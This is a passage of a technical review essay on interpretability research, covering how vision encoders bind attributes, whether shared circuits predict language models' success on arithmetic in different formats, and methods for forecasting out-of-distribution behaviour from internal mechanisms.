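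These angles differ somewhat from those in the theorem. Uselis and colleagues' proof requires the change from red to blue to be orthogonal to the change from circle to square, but does not restrict the angle between "red" and "blue". Lu and colleagues compare the concepts' own vectors, including those of two concepts of the same kind, such as "jump" and "walk" in one command. Their results support the general idea that similar directions are risky, but do not test the theorem.

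### Twenty-six encoders and a binding test

Chung and Kim (2026) report apparently contrary evidence in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*. They tested whether vision models represent which shape is where. Each trial compared a picture of two coloured shapes, such as a triangle on the left and a square on the right, with four other pictures. One had the same arrangement in entirely different colours, two had the shapes swapped, and one showed the same shape twice. The model's choice was the picture whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the first picture's vector.

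Across 26 pretrained encoders, Chung and Kim compared accuracy on this task with several properties of the encoders' vectors for ordinary photographs. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the main axes of those vectors, from largest to smallest, and D is the number of dimensions, then

participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / (D Σλᵢ²), isotropy = 1 − λ₁/Σλᵢ.

Both are high when the vectors spread out evenly in many directions. Neither had much to do with binding.

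| Measure | Correlation with binding accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 0.10 |
| Isotropy | 0.11 |
| Isotropy among neighbouring images | 0.02 |
| Effective rank of the Jacobian | 0.69 |

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives describing how each number in the output vector responds to a small change in each pixel. Its singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the output responds to changes in different directions. The effective rank, (Σσᵢ)²/Σσᵢ², measures roughly how many directions strongly affect the output. Four equal values give 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.6. Chung and Kim estimated the effective rank from 32 random directions per image, so their estimates could not exceed 32. The encoders' effective ranks ranged from 14 to 30.

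They interpret this to mean that binding depends on how an encoder responds to changes in a particular image, which the overall spread of its vectors does not measure. They also found that the effective rank predicted how well 13 versions of CLIP chose between correct and subtly wrong captions for photographs, again with r = 0.69. Accuracy at classifying ordinary photographs predicted this almost as well (r = 0.67), but lost most of its predictive value once they controlled for the effective rank and model architecture.

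The 0.69 for binding warrants caution because only five of the 26 encoders scored above the 25% expected from guessing. The best, Barlow Twins, scored 44.6%, while one version of EVA-CLIP scored 9%. A score that far below chance means the encoder systematically favoured wrong pictures. Colour may be the cause, since the procedure excludes the first picture's colours from the correct answer but does not clearly exclude them from every wrong one. For most encoders, the test may therefore measure susceptibility to misleading cues rather than binding.

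The three highest scores came from the only three ResNet-50 encoders, all of which had an effective rank of about 29 or 30. Among the other 23 encoders, the correlation falls to about 0.46. Chung and Kim attribute the high ranks to training objectives. Barlow Twins and VICReg, the two highest scorers, penalise outputs that vary together, which should keep the encoder sensitive in many directions. But the third ResNet, SwAV, has no such penalty and had the highest effective rank of all. Architecture could therefore account for much of the pattern, even though untrained versions of the 26 encoders showed no relationship between effective rank and binding.

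As a control, Chung and Kim used a simpler task of detecting whether two pictures had the same arrangement. Scores on this task and effective rank together explained 78% of the variation in binding accuracy. Half of the pairs with different arrangements had their shapes swapped, and the other half had one shape changed. Five encoders scored exactly 75%, about what a model would get by noticing every changed shape and no swaps. The control may therefore reflect sensitivity to which shapes are present more than to their arrangement.

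### One sum for two scenes

Participation ratio and isotropy describe how points are distributed, regardless of what each point represents. Randomly reassigning an encoder's vectors to images would leave both measures unchanged, but colour and shape would no longer have consistent directions. These measures therefore cannot show whether the representations of parts, such as colour and shape, add up to the representation of the whole. Chung and Kim did not measure the geometry in the theorem, so their near-zero correlations are not evidence against that geometry.

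The abilities differ as well. Uselis and colleagues ask whether readouts can identify the value of each variable. Binding asks which values go together, and a sum of parts can lose that information, as it did for "John loves Mary". Compare two scenes:

- a red circle and a blue square: u_red + v_circle + u_blue + v_square
- a blue circle and a red square: u_blue + v_circle + u_red + v_square

The two scenes have identical sums, so any readout receives the same vector for both and cannot tell them apart, however powerful it is. Every colour and shape can still be decoded perfectly. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their list of variables does not capture which attributes belong to which object.

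Chung and Kim give a similar argument, in which an encoder adds up one vector for each object. The argument doesn't quite work as stated, because the sum for "triangle left, square right" equals the sum for the swapped picture only if each object's vector is a shape vector plus a position vector. If an object's vector can depend on the combination of shape and position, the two sums generally differ. Addition therefore causes the failure only when it combines attributes without recording which object each belongs to.

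One remedy is to make the variables more specific. If "red on the left" and "red on the right" have different vectors, the two scenes get different sums and a linear readout can recover the colour of the left-hand object. The factorisation is still linear, but its parts are now combinations of colour and position.

A linear readout of position-specific parts still cannot answer every binding question. Suppose it must detect a red circle in either position. Its score should be above a threshold for "red circle left, blue square right" and "blue square left, red circle right", and below it for "red square left, blue circle right" and "blue circle left, red square right". The first two scenes together contain the same eight position-specific parts as the last two, so the two pairs have equal total scores and no threshold can separate them. The same obstacle prevented Lippl and Stachenfeld's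 models from grouping A with C. Overcoming it requires a nonlinear step, such as a neuron that responds to the conjunction of red and circle in one position, or Smolensky's products of vectors.

Representations that add orthogonal parts are therefore well suited to recognising familiar attributes in a new combination, while binding needs a representation that also marks which attributes belong together. A model could have either property without the other. Both studies tested DINO and CLIP models. Uselis and colleagues decoded attributes from them well, but Chung and Kim found that they mostly failed to match arrangements. The readouts may also explain some of this contrast. Uselis and colleagues trained a probe for each variable, which could ignore irrelevant directions, whereas Chung and Kim compared whole vectors by cosine similarity, so any large difference in colour or texture could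 outweigh the arrangement. Chung and Kim deliberately avoided trained readouts and do not claim that the models lack information about arrangement.

### Nobody has moved the vectors

Orthogonal addition has been proved necessary only for a fixed encoder that meets all three of Uselis and colleagues' requirements. It has also been proved, without any assumption about training, that binding cannot be read from a sum of bare attributes. The links between geometry and accuracy in trained vision and language models, and between the Jacobian and binding, are correlations. None of these studies changed a trained model's geometry to see whether its errors changed.

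Lu and colleagues came closest to an experiment when they varied the training data on SCAN. Models trained on more distinct commands developed more evenly spread concept vectors and made fewer errors. But the extra commands could have reduced errors in some other way and changed the geometry only as a by-product.

An experimenter could test this directly in one of the same small models by rotating the vector for "jump" towards the vector for "twice". The test would be whether commands containing both words began to fail while other commands with "jump" still worked. Any rotation might do some damage, because the later layers were trained with "jump" in its old position. Comparing the result with a rotation of the same size towards a word that isn't in the command would show how much of the damage came from interference.

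## Does reuse of components predict success on new tasks?

A model may be more likely to solve an unfamiliar problem if it uses the same components it uses for a familiar one. Overlap between circuits doesn't show that two tasks share a computation, but it could still help predict success, just as geometry helped predict which combinations would fail.

In the most direct test, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared sums written in numerals with the same sums written in words (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*).

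### The same sum in four formats

De Varda and colleagues gave 2,000 addition and subtraction problems to 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Each problem had two or three numbers of two or three digits. They wrote each one in digits ("44 + 22 ="), in English words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), and in Spanish and Italian words.

To find the circuit for a format, they paired each problem with a copy in which the plus and minus signs were swapped. They then used attribution patching to estimate which MLP neurons made the model prefer its answer to the original over its answer to the copy. They scored neurons only at the last position of the prompt. They used the model's own answers because using the correct answers would have picked out neurons that favour the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

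The circuit for each format was the 1% of neurons with the highest average scores. Two measures compare a verbal format with the numeric circuit *S*:

- **Overlap** is the Jaccard index of the two circuits. It describes a whole format in one model.
- **Loading** describes a single problem. It is the sum of that problem's attribution scores over the neurons in the numeric circuit:

loading(x) = Σ_{u∈S} attributionᵤ(x).

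The researchers scaled the model's preference to run from 0 to 1. If the neurons' effects were additive, a loading of 0.6 would mean that restoring the numeric circuit's activity restores 60% of the preference.

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the numeric circuit | Correlation of overlap with accuracy across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 (p = 0.003) |
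| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 (p = 0.04) |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (p = 0.10) |

The overlaps are small but well above chance. Two random sets of 1% would have an index of about 0.005, and an index of 0.145 means the two circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. In every model, English overlapped most with numerals, followed by Spanish and then Italian.

Loading also helped predict which individual problems a model would solve. It was significantly higher for correct answers in 12 of the 13 models in English, 11 in Spanish and 9 in Italian. The median correlation in English was 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation.

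Because attribution patching is an approximation, the researchers also copied the numeric circuit's real activations from the original problem into the version with changed signs. The model was more likely to have solved the problem when this patch restored more of the preference. The relationship was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much stronger than for random neurons.

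### Why low loading is more informative

Accuracy was close to zero when loading was very low. Higher loading went with higher accuracy, but also with more uncertainty about whether the model would succeed. The numeric circuit seems necessary for these problems but not sufficient. A model also has to turn the words into quantities, move them to the last position and write out the result. If it misreads "forty-four" as 40, the circuit may correctly add the wrong numbers. Loading would still be high, because it measures support for whatever answer the model gave.

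Base rates also make failure easier to predict. The median model got 93% of the Italian problems wrong, so always predicting failure would usually have been right. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is greatest when the chance of success is 50%, so any measure that separates hopeless problems from merely difficult ones will predict failure more reliably than success. In a format that models usually handle well, high loading could predict success more reliably than low loading predicts failure.

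### Probes and answer entropy

In Llama-3.1-8B, de Varda and colleagues compared loading with two probes and two measures of the model's confidence. They trained the probes on 2,000 other numeric problems to predict whether the model would answer correctly, then applied them to the verbal formats. Of these four alternatives to loading, the best predictor was answer entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible first tokens of the answer. The table gives the share of variation in correctness that each measure accounted for when the researchers combined all five.

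| | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Answer entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes in every format. The probes had been excellent on numerals, so their main problem was that they didn't generalize to the other formats. Entropy was about as good as loading in English and clearly better in the other two languages. It also takes less work to compute, since it doesn't require a circuit. Loading added some information that none of the other measures supplied, so the best forecast would use both loading and entropy.

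Numerals are a convenient reference format because models are good at them, but other formats also work. The team took a sample of problems from each format, 80% of which Llama-3.1-8B had answered correctly. The circuit found in any one format predicted success in every other format, with correlations of 0.26 to 0.53. A circuit found using only numeric problems that the model got wrong barely predicted success (−0.05 to 0.11). That circuit came from 400 problems, while the one found on correct answers came from 1,600, so noise may explain some of the difference.

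### Symbols, word problems and code

Two other 2026 studies examined arithmetic across formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) compared arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They ranked MLP neurons in the later layers by importance at the position where the model produces its answer, and kept those that ranked highly in all three formats.

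The 8-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the researchers replaced all but 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer with their average values. Removing only the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

When the model solved a problem as code or as a word problem but failed on the symbolic version, Naganna and colleagues copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying activations from about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and using larger sets corrected 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than separate circuits for each format.

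This is weaker evidence about the cause of failure than it seems. The two runs had the same numbers and so the same answer, which the model had to produce as a single token. Most of the roles the researchers assigned to the shared addition neurons concerned the result, such as its digits or approximate size, rather than the numbers to be added, so copying the neurons' activity may have supplied the answer. The experiment does show that the neurons write answers compatibly across formats, but the original mistake could have happened much earlier. The neurons' roles were also similar across formats but not identical. On average, 30.6% of the neurons had exactly the same roles in all three.

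In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used EAP-IG to find the most important 2.5% of connections for ten tasks in each of five models. They then tested each task's circuit on the other tasks, with every connection outside the circuit carrying activity from a corrupted prompt. The score is the proportion of the normal preference for the right answer that remains. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B:

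| Task the circuit came from | Tested on sums in numerals | Tested on sums in number words |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in numerals | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Sums in number words | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Writing a formula out in words | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Circuits for arithmetic worked almost equally well in either format, and the two circuits for sums shared more connections than the circuits for most pairs of tasks did. The grammar circuit did much worse. But the circuit for writing out a formula, which requires no calculation, preserved most of what the arithmetic circuit did. Kisako and colleagues suspect that this circuit was larger than its task needed. It transferred less well when they used the smallest circuit that met a fixed standard for each task.

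In both studies, different formats used some of the same arithmetic components, but the studies examined different parts of the model. Naganna and colleagues looked at late neurons and left attention and the earlier layers intact, where a model probably has to treat a word problem differently from an equation. Kisako and colleagues included connections throughout the model and found that the word-problem circuit behaved partly like the circuits for sums and partly like those for converting formulas to and from words. Word problems may therefore need extra steps before they reach the same late stage. This would fit the findings on loading, since a model is likely to fail on a problem that never properly engages the late stage.

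Neither study predicted success on new tasks. Naganna and colleagues needed a successful run in another format before they could repair a failure, and Kisako and colleagues measured how well circuits transfer but did not use those measurements to predict accuracy.

### Testing a variable in familiar prompts

Another approach is to check whether the model has computed the right kind of intermediate result. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, call their main method counterfactual simulation. In the names task, it works like this:

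1. Identify an intermediate variable that the model uses. Here it is whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence.
2. Use familiar prompts to find the subspace that holds this variable. The researchers train a rotation of the activation space until swapping the subspace between two prompts changes the answer as expected.
3. Run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with names in another language. Save the contents of the subspace and note which name the model chose.
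4. Copy the saved contents into *k* familiar prompts that the model normally gets right. If it chose the second name in step 3, a prompt that lists John and then Mary should now produce "Mary", while one that lists Mary and then John should produce "John".
5. Calculate the proportion of these prompts that give the expected answer:

score = (number of expected answers) / k.

A high score predicts that the model answered the unfamiliar prompt correctly. The reasoning is that a value computed in the usual way should work in other prompts, unlike a garbled one. The score can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. However, a model that clearly represented the wrong position could still get a high score, so the method detects broken processing better than this kind of error.

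The other four tasks were judging whether a price falls within a range, recalling facts about people and places, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter. Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the original prompts and on two altered versions of each task. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

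| Task and alteration | Best confidence measure | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Price range, with a different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Facts, with different worked examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Harry Potter, with longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

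Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and scored 13.84% higher on average than earlier methods. Its advantage was greatest where the researchers understood the task's mechanism well. On the original exam questions, the best confidence measure did slightly better than counterfactual simulation (0.81 against 0.79). Huang and colleagues point out that these questions cover many subjects and share little except the multiple-choice format, so the researchers knew only a small part of the mechanism. Counterfactual simulation also requires many model runs for each prediction.

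Some representations in early layers had a strong causal effect on the answer but did not predict whether it was correct. The model probably computes them correctly even when it later makes a mistake, and a good predictor has to come from a step that sometimes goes wrong.

### Useful signs that are not causes

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably indicate its behaviour. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an exception in small transformers that classified strings of brackets. In training, every acceptable string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, as in "(())", while the other strings had neither property. A model could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check their nesting. The two rules give different answers for ")(", which has equal numbers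 but is not properly nested.

The researchers trained 270 models, all of which were at least 99% accurate on familiar kinds of string. They looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. If a model had a head that did this on familiar strings, it usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. This held both among two-layer models and among three-layer models, so depth did not explain it.

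However, the most common type of head worked against the nesting rule. When the researchers removed its attention pattern, models followed the rule more closely. The head might be a by-product of learning about nesting, or it might malfunction on unfamiliar strings. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions. A similar attention pattern predicted which rule they would follow, but removing it barely changed their behaviour on unfamiliar sentences.

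The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Huang and colleagues predicted which answers from one model would be correct, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many models had learned. A by-product can identify the rule if training reliably produces the two together. To confirm this, researchers need many similar models whose behaviour they have already tested, and nobody has hundreds of copies of a large language model trained from different starting points.

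### Circuit stability

Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, asks how consistently a model uses the same circuit across versions of one task. For each connection *e* in the model, Sun defines

c(e) = average of (performance measure with *e* ablated − performance measure of the full model).

The list of these values for all connections is a "soft circuit", which gives every connection a degree of importance instead of counting it as in or out. Sun then divides the task into subtasks, such as additions with different numbers of digits, and finds a soft circuit for each. The similarity K of two soft circuits is the rank correlation between them. A model is ε-stable if

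average of K(c_s, c_s′) over pairs of subtasks > ε

for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

Suppose three connections have importances of 5, 3 and 1 in one subtask and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in another. Their ranks are the same, so K is 1, although each importance is ten times smaller in the second. In a model with tens of thousands of connections, the order of the many unimportant ones can also strongly affect K.

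In the first experiment, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, and each of the 64 combinations of lengths counted as a subtask. The soft circuits fell into about five groups, largely according to which number was longer. A model that applied the rule a + b = b + a would not need to treat the two orders differently. Gemma's accuracy also differed between the two orders, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, and was generally higher with the longer number first.

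The second experiment tested phi-1.5 on logical expressions. If an expression contains only "not" and a truth value, adding brackets does not change the answer. But the model used different circuits with and without brackets, and adding them reduced its performance by 40%. Brackets can change the answer when an expression also contains "and" or "or". The model again used different circuits, but its performance was fairly steady. The change of circuit was therefore a bad sign in the first case and a reasonable adjustment in the second, so anyone using circuit stability to predict performance has to know in advance which differences between problems should matter.

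In a third experiment, asking two larger models to write out their reasoning on sports questions increased both accuracy and stability. Here Sun split the questions at random, so stability measured how little the soft circuits varied between samples of the same task.

The results link stability to generalisation, but mostly by comparing circuits and accuracy on the same subtasks. A stricter test would choose a prediction rule using some subtasks, then use it to predict accuracy on others.

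### Ability, tokens, samples and methods

General ability could explain much of the correlation across models in the arithmetic study. Better models may have more organised circuits and know more number words. If overlap and accuracy each had a correlation of 0.85 with general ability and were otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other would be about 0.72, almost as high as the 0.75 in English. Comparing formats or individual problems within one model removes this explanation, but other factors could still affect both overlap and accuracy. Models have probably read more English than Italian, and problems with more digits or terms may produce lower loading and more mistakes. De Varda and colleagues controlled for confidence and the probes' predictions, but did not include the number of digits or terms in that comparison.

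Shared tokens are a less likely explanation. Kisako and colleagues found good transfer between "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", although both the questions and the answers use different words. The circuit for copying a formula into words differed from the one for solving it, even though the formula was the same. Shared tokens could more easily explain the neurons Naganna and colleagues found, because every format ended in the same numeral.

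With 13 models, the correlations are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and −0.11 to 0.81 for Italian, so the data cannot show that overlap is a worse predictor in Italian than in English. Several models also come from the same family, so the effective sample is even smaller.

The choice of discovery method may matter just as much, since two methods can find largely different circuits for the same task. The patching check by de Varda and colleagues confirmed the effect of the neurons they had selected, but another method might have selected others. Even with one method, small changes to a task can change the circuit it finds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. In one pair of variants, the first variant's circuit preserved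 only 39% of performance on the second variant, compared with 93% for the second variant's own circuit. The second variant's circuit preserved 96% of performance on the first, compared with 108% for the first variant's own circuit. The overlap between the two circuits, a Jaccard index of 0.46, is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted which transfer would fail.

### How new were the tasks?

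Most of these predictions concern mild forms of novelty.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers predicted or compared |
|---|---|---|
| de Varda and colleagues | Format and language | Accuracy by format, model and problem |
| Huang and colleagues | Wording, language or irrelevant details | Whether each answer was correct |
| Li and colleagues | Inputs on which two rules disagree | Which rule each model would follow |
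| Sun | Number length and expression structure | Accuracy on groups of problems |

The formats are new only relative to the reference circuit, since the models' pretraining data almost certainly included sums written in words. Sun's longer numbers and nested expressions are closer to a test of compositional generalisation, but they may also have appeared in the training text.

Most studies that compare different tasks have found reuse but have not used it to predict success on new tasks. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed that Llama-3.1-8B uses one addition mechanism for months and other repeating cycles. When asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. This suggests that the model should handle any new cycle whose items it can convert to numbers and back, which researchers could test.

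In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) disabled neurons from one cyclic task's circuit while Qwen2.5-7B performed another, then replaced those neurons' activity with activity from the first task. The circuits overlapped little (median Jaccard index 0.12). Replacement activity from a problem with the same shift, such as two steps forward, still restored much more of the lost performance than activity from a problem with a different shift. But a different shift from the same starting point also gives a different result, so the neurons may have encoded the position of the answer rather than the operation. Among tasks with the same shift, neither overlap nor a finer measure of similarity between operations predicted how well the transfer worked.

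Overlap between two tasks' circuits might help a model transfer a skill, but it can also make the skill easier to overwrite. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) tested 24 pairs of tasks and found that fine-tuning on one task damaged performance on the other more when their circuits shared more components. Freezing the shared components prevented part of the loss.

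*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) comes closest to predicting performance on a new task before testing it. It used function vectors to forecast how accuracy on each of 26 composite tasks would develop during pretraining. Each forecast left out the task's own results and used those of tasks with similar vectors. The forecasts explained 67% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model, but were weaker for some tasks, including one that combined translation into French with capital letters (51%). The composite tasks were new combinations from familiar families, and the strongest forecasts also drew on results from other composite tasks. In recurrent networks, existing motifs helped explain which held-out tasks were easy to learn, but those tasks also belonged to a familiar family.

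None of these studies predicted success on a wholly new task family before testing it, and one result from Kisako and colleagues suggests that overlap could mislead such predictions. They compared finding the first operation in an arithmetic expression with finding the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. Qwen3-8B was 100% accurate on the first task and 90% accurate on the second, but the circuits hardly transferred. The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions, where the expression circuit scored 0.57, and the expression circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, where the sentence circuit scored 0.69. Anyone using either circuit to predict performance on the other task would have wrongly expected failure, because the model had another way to do that task.
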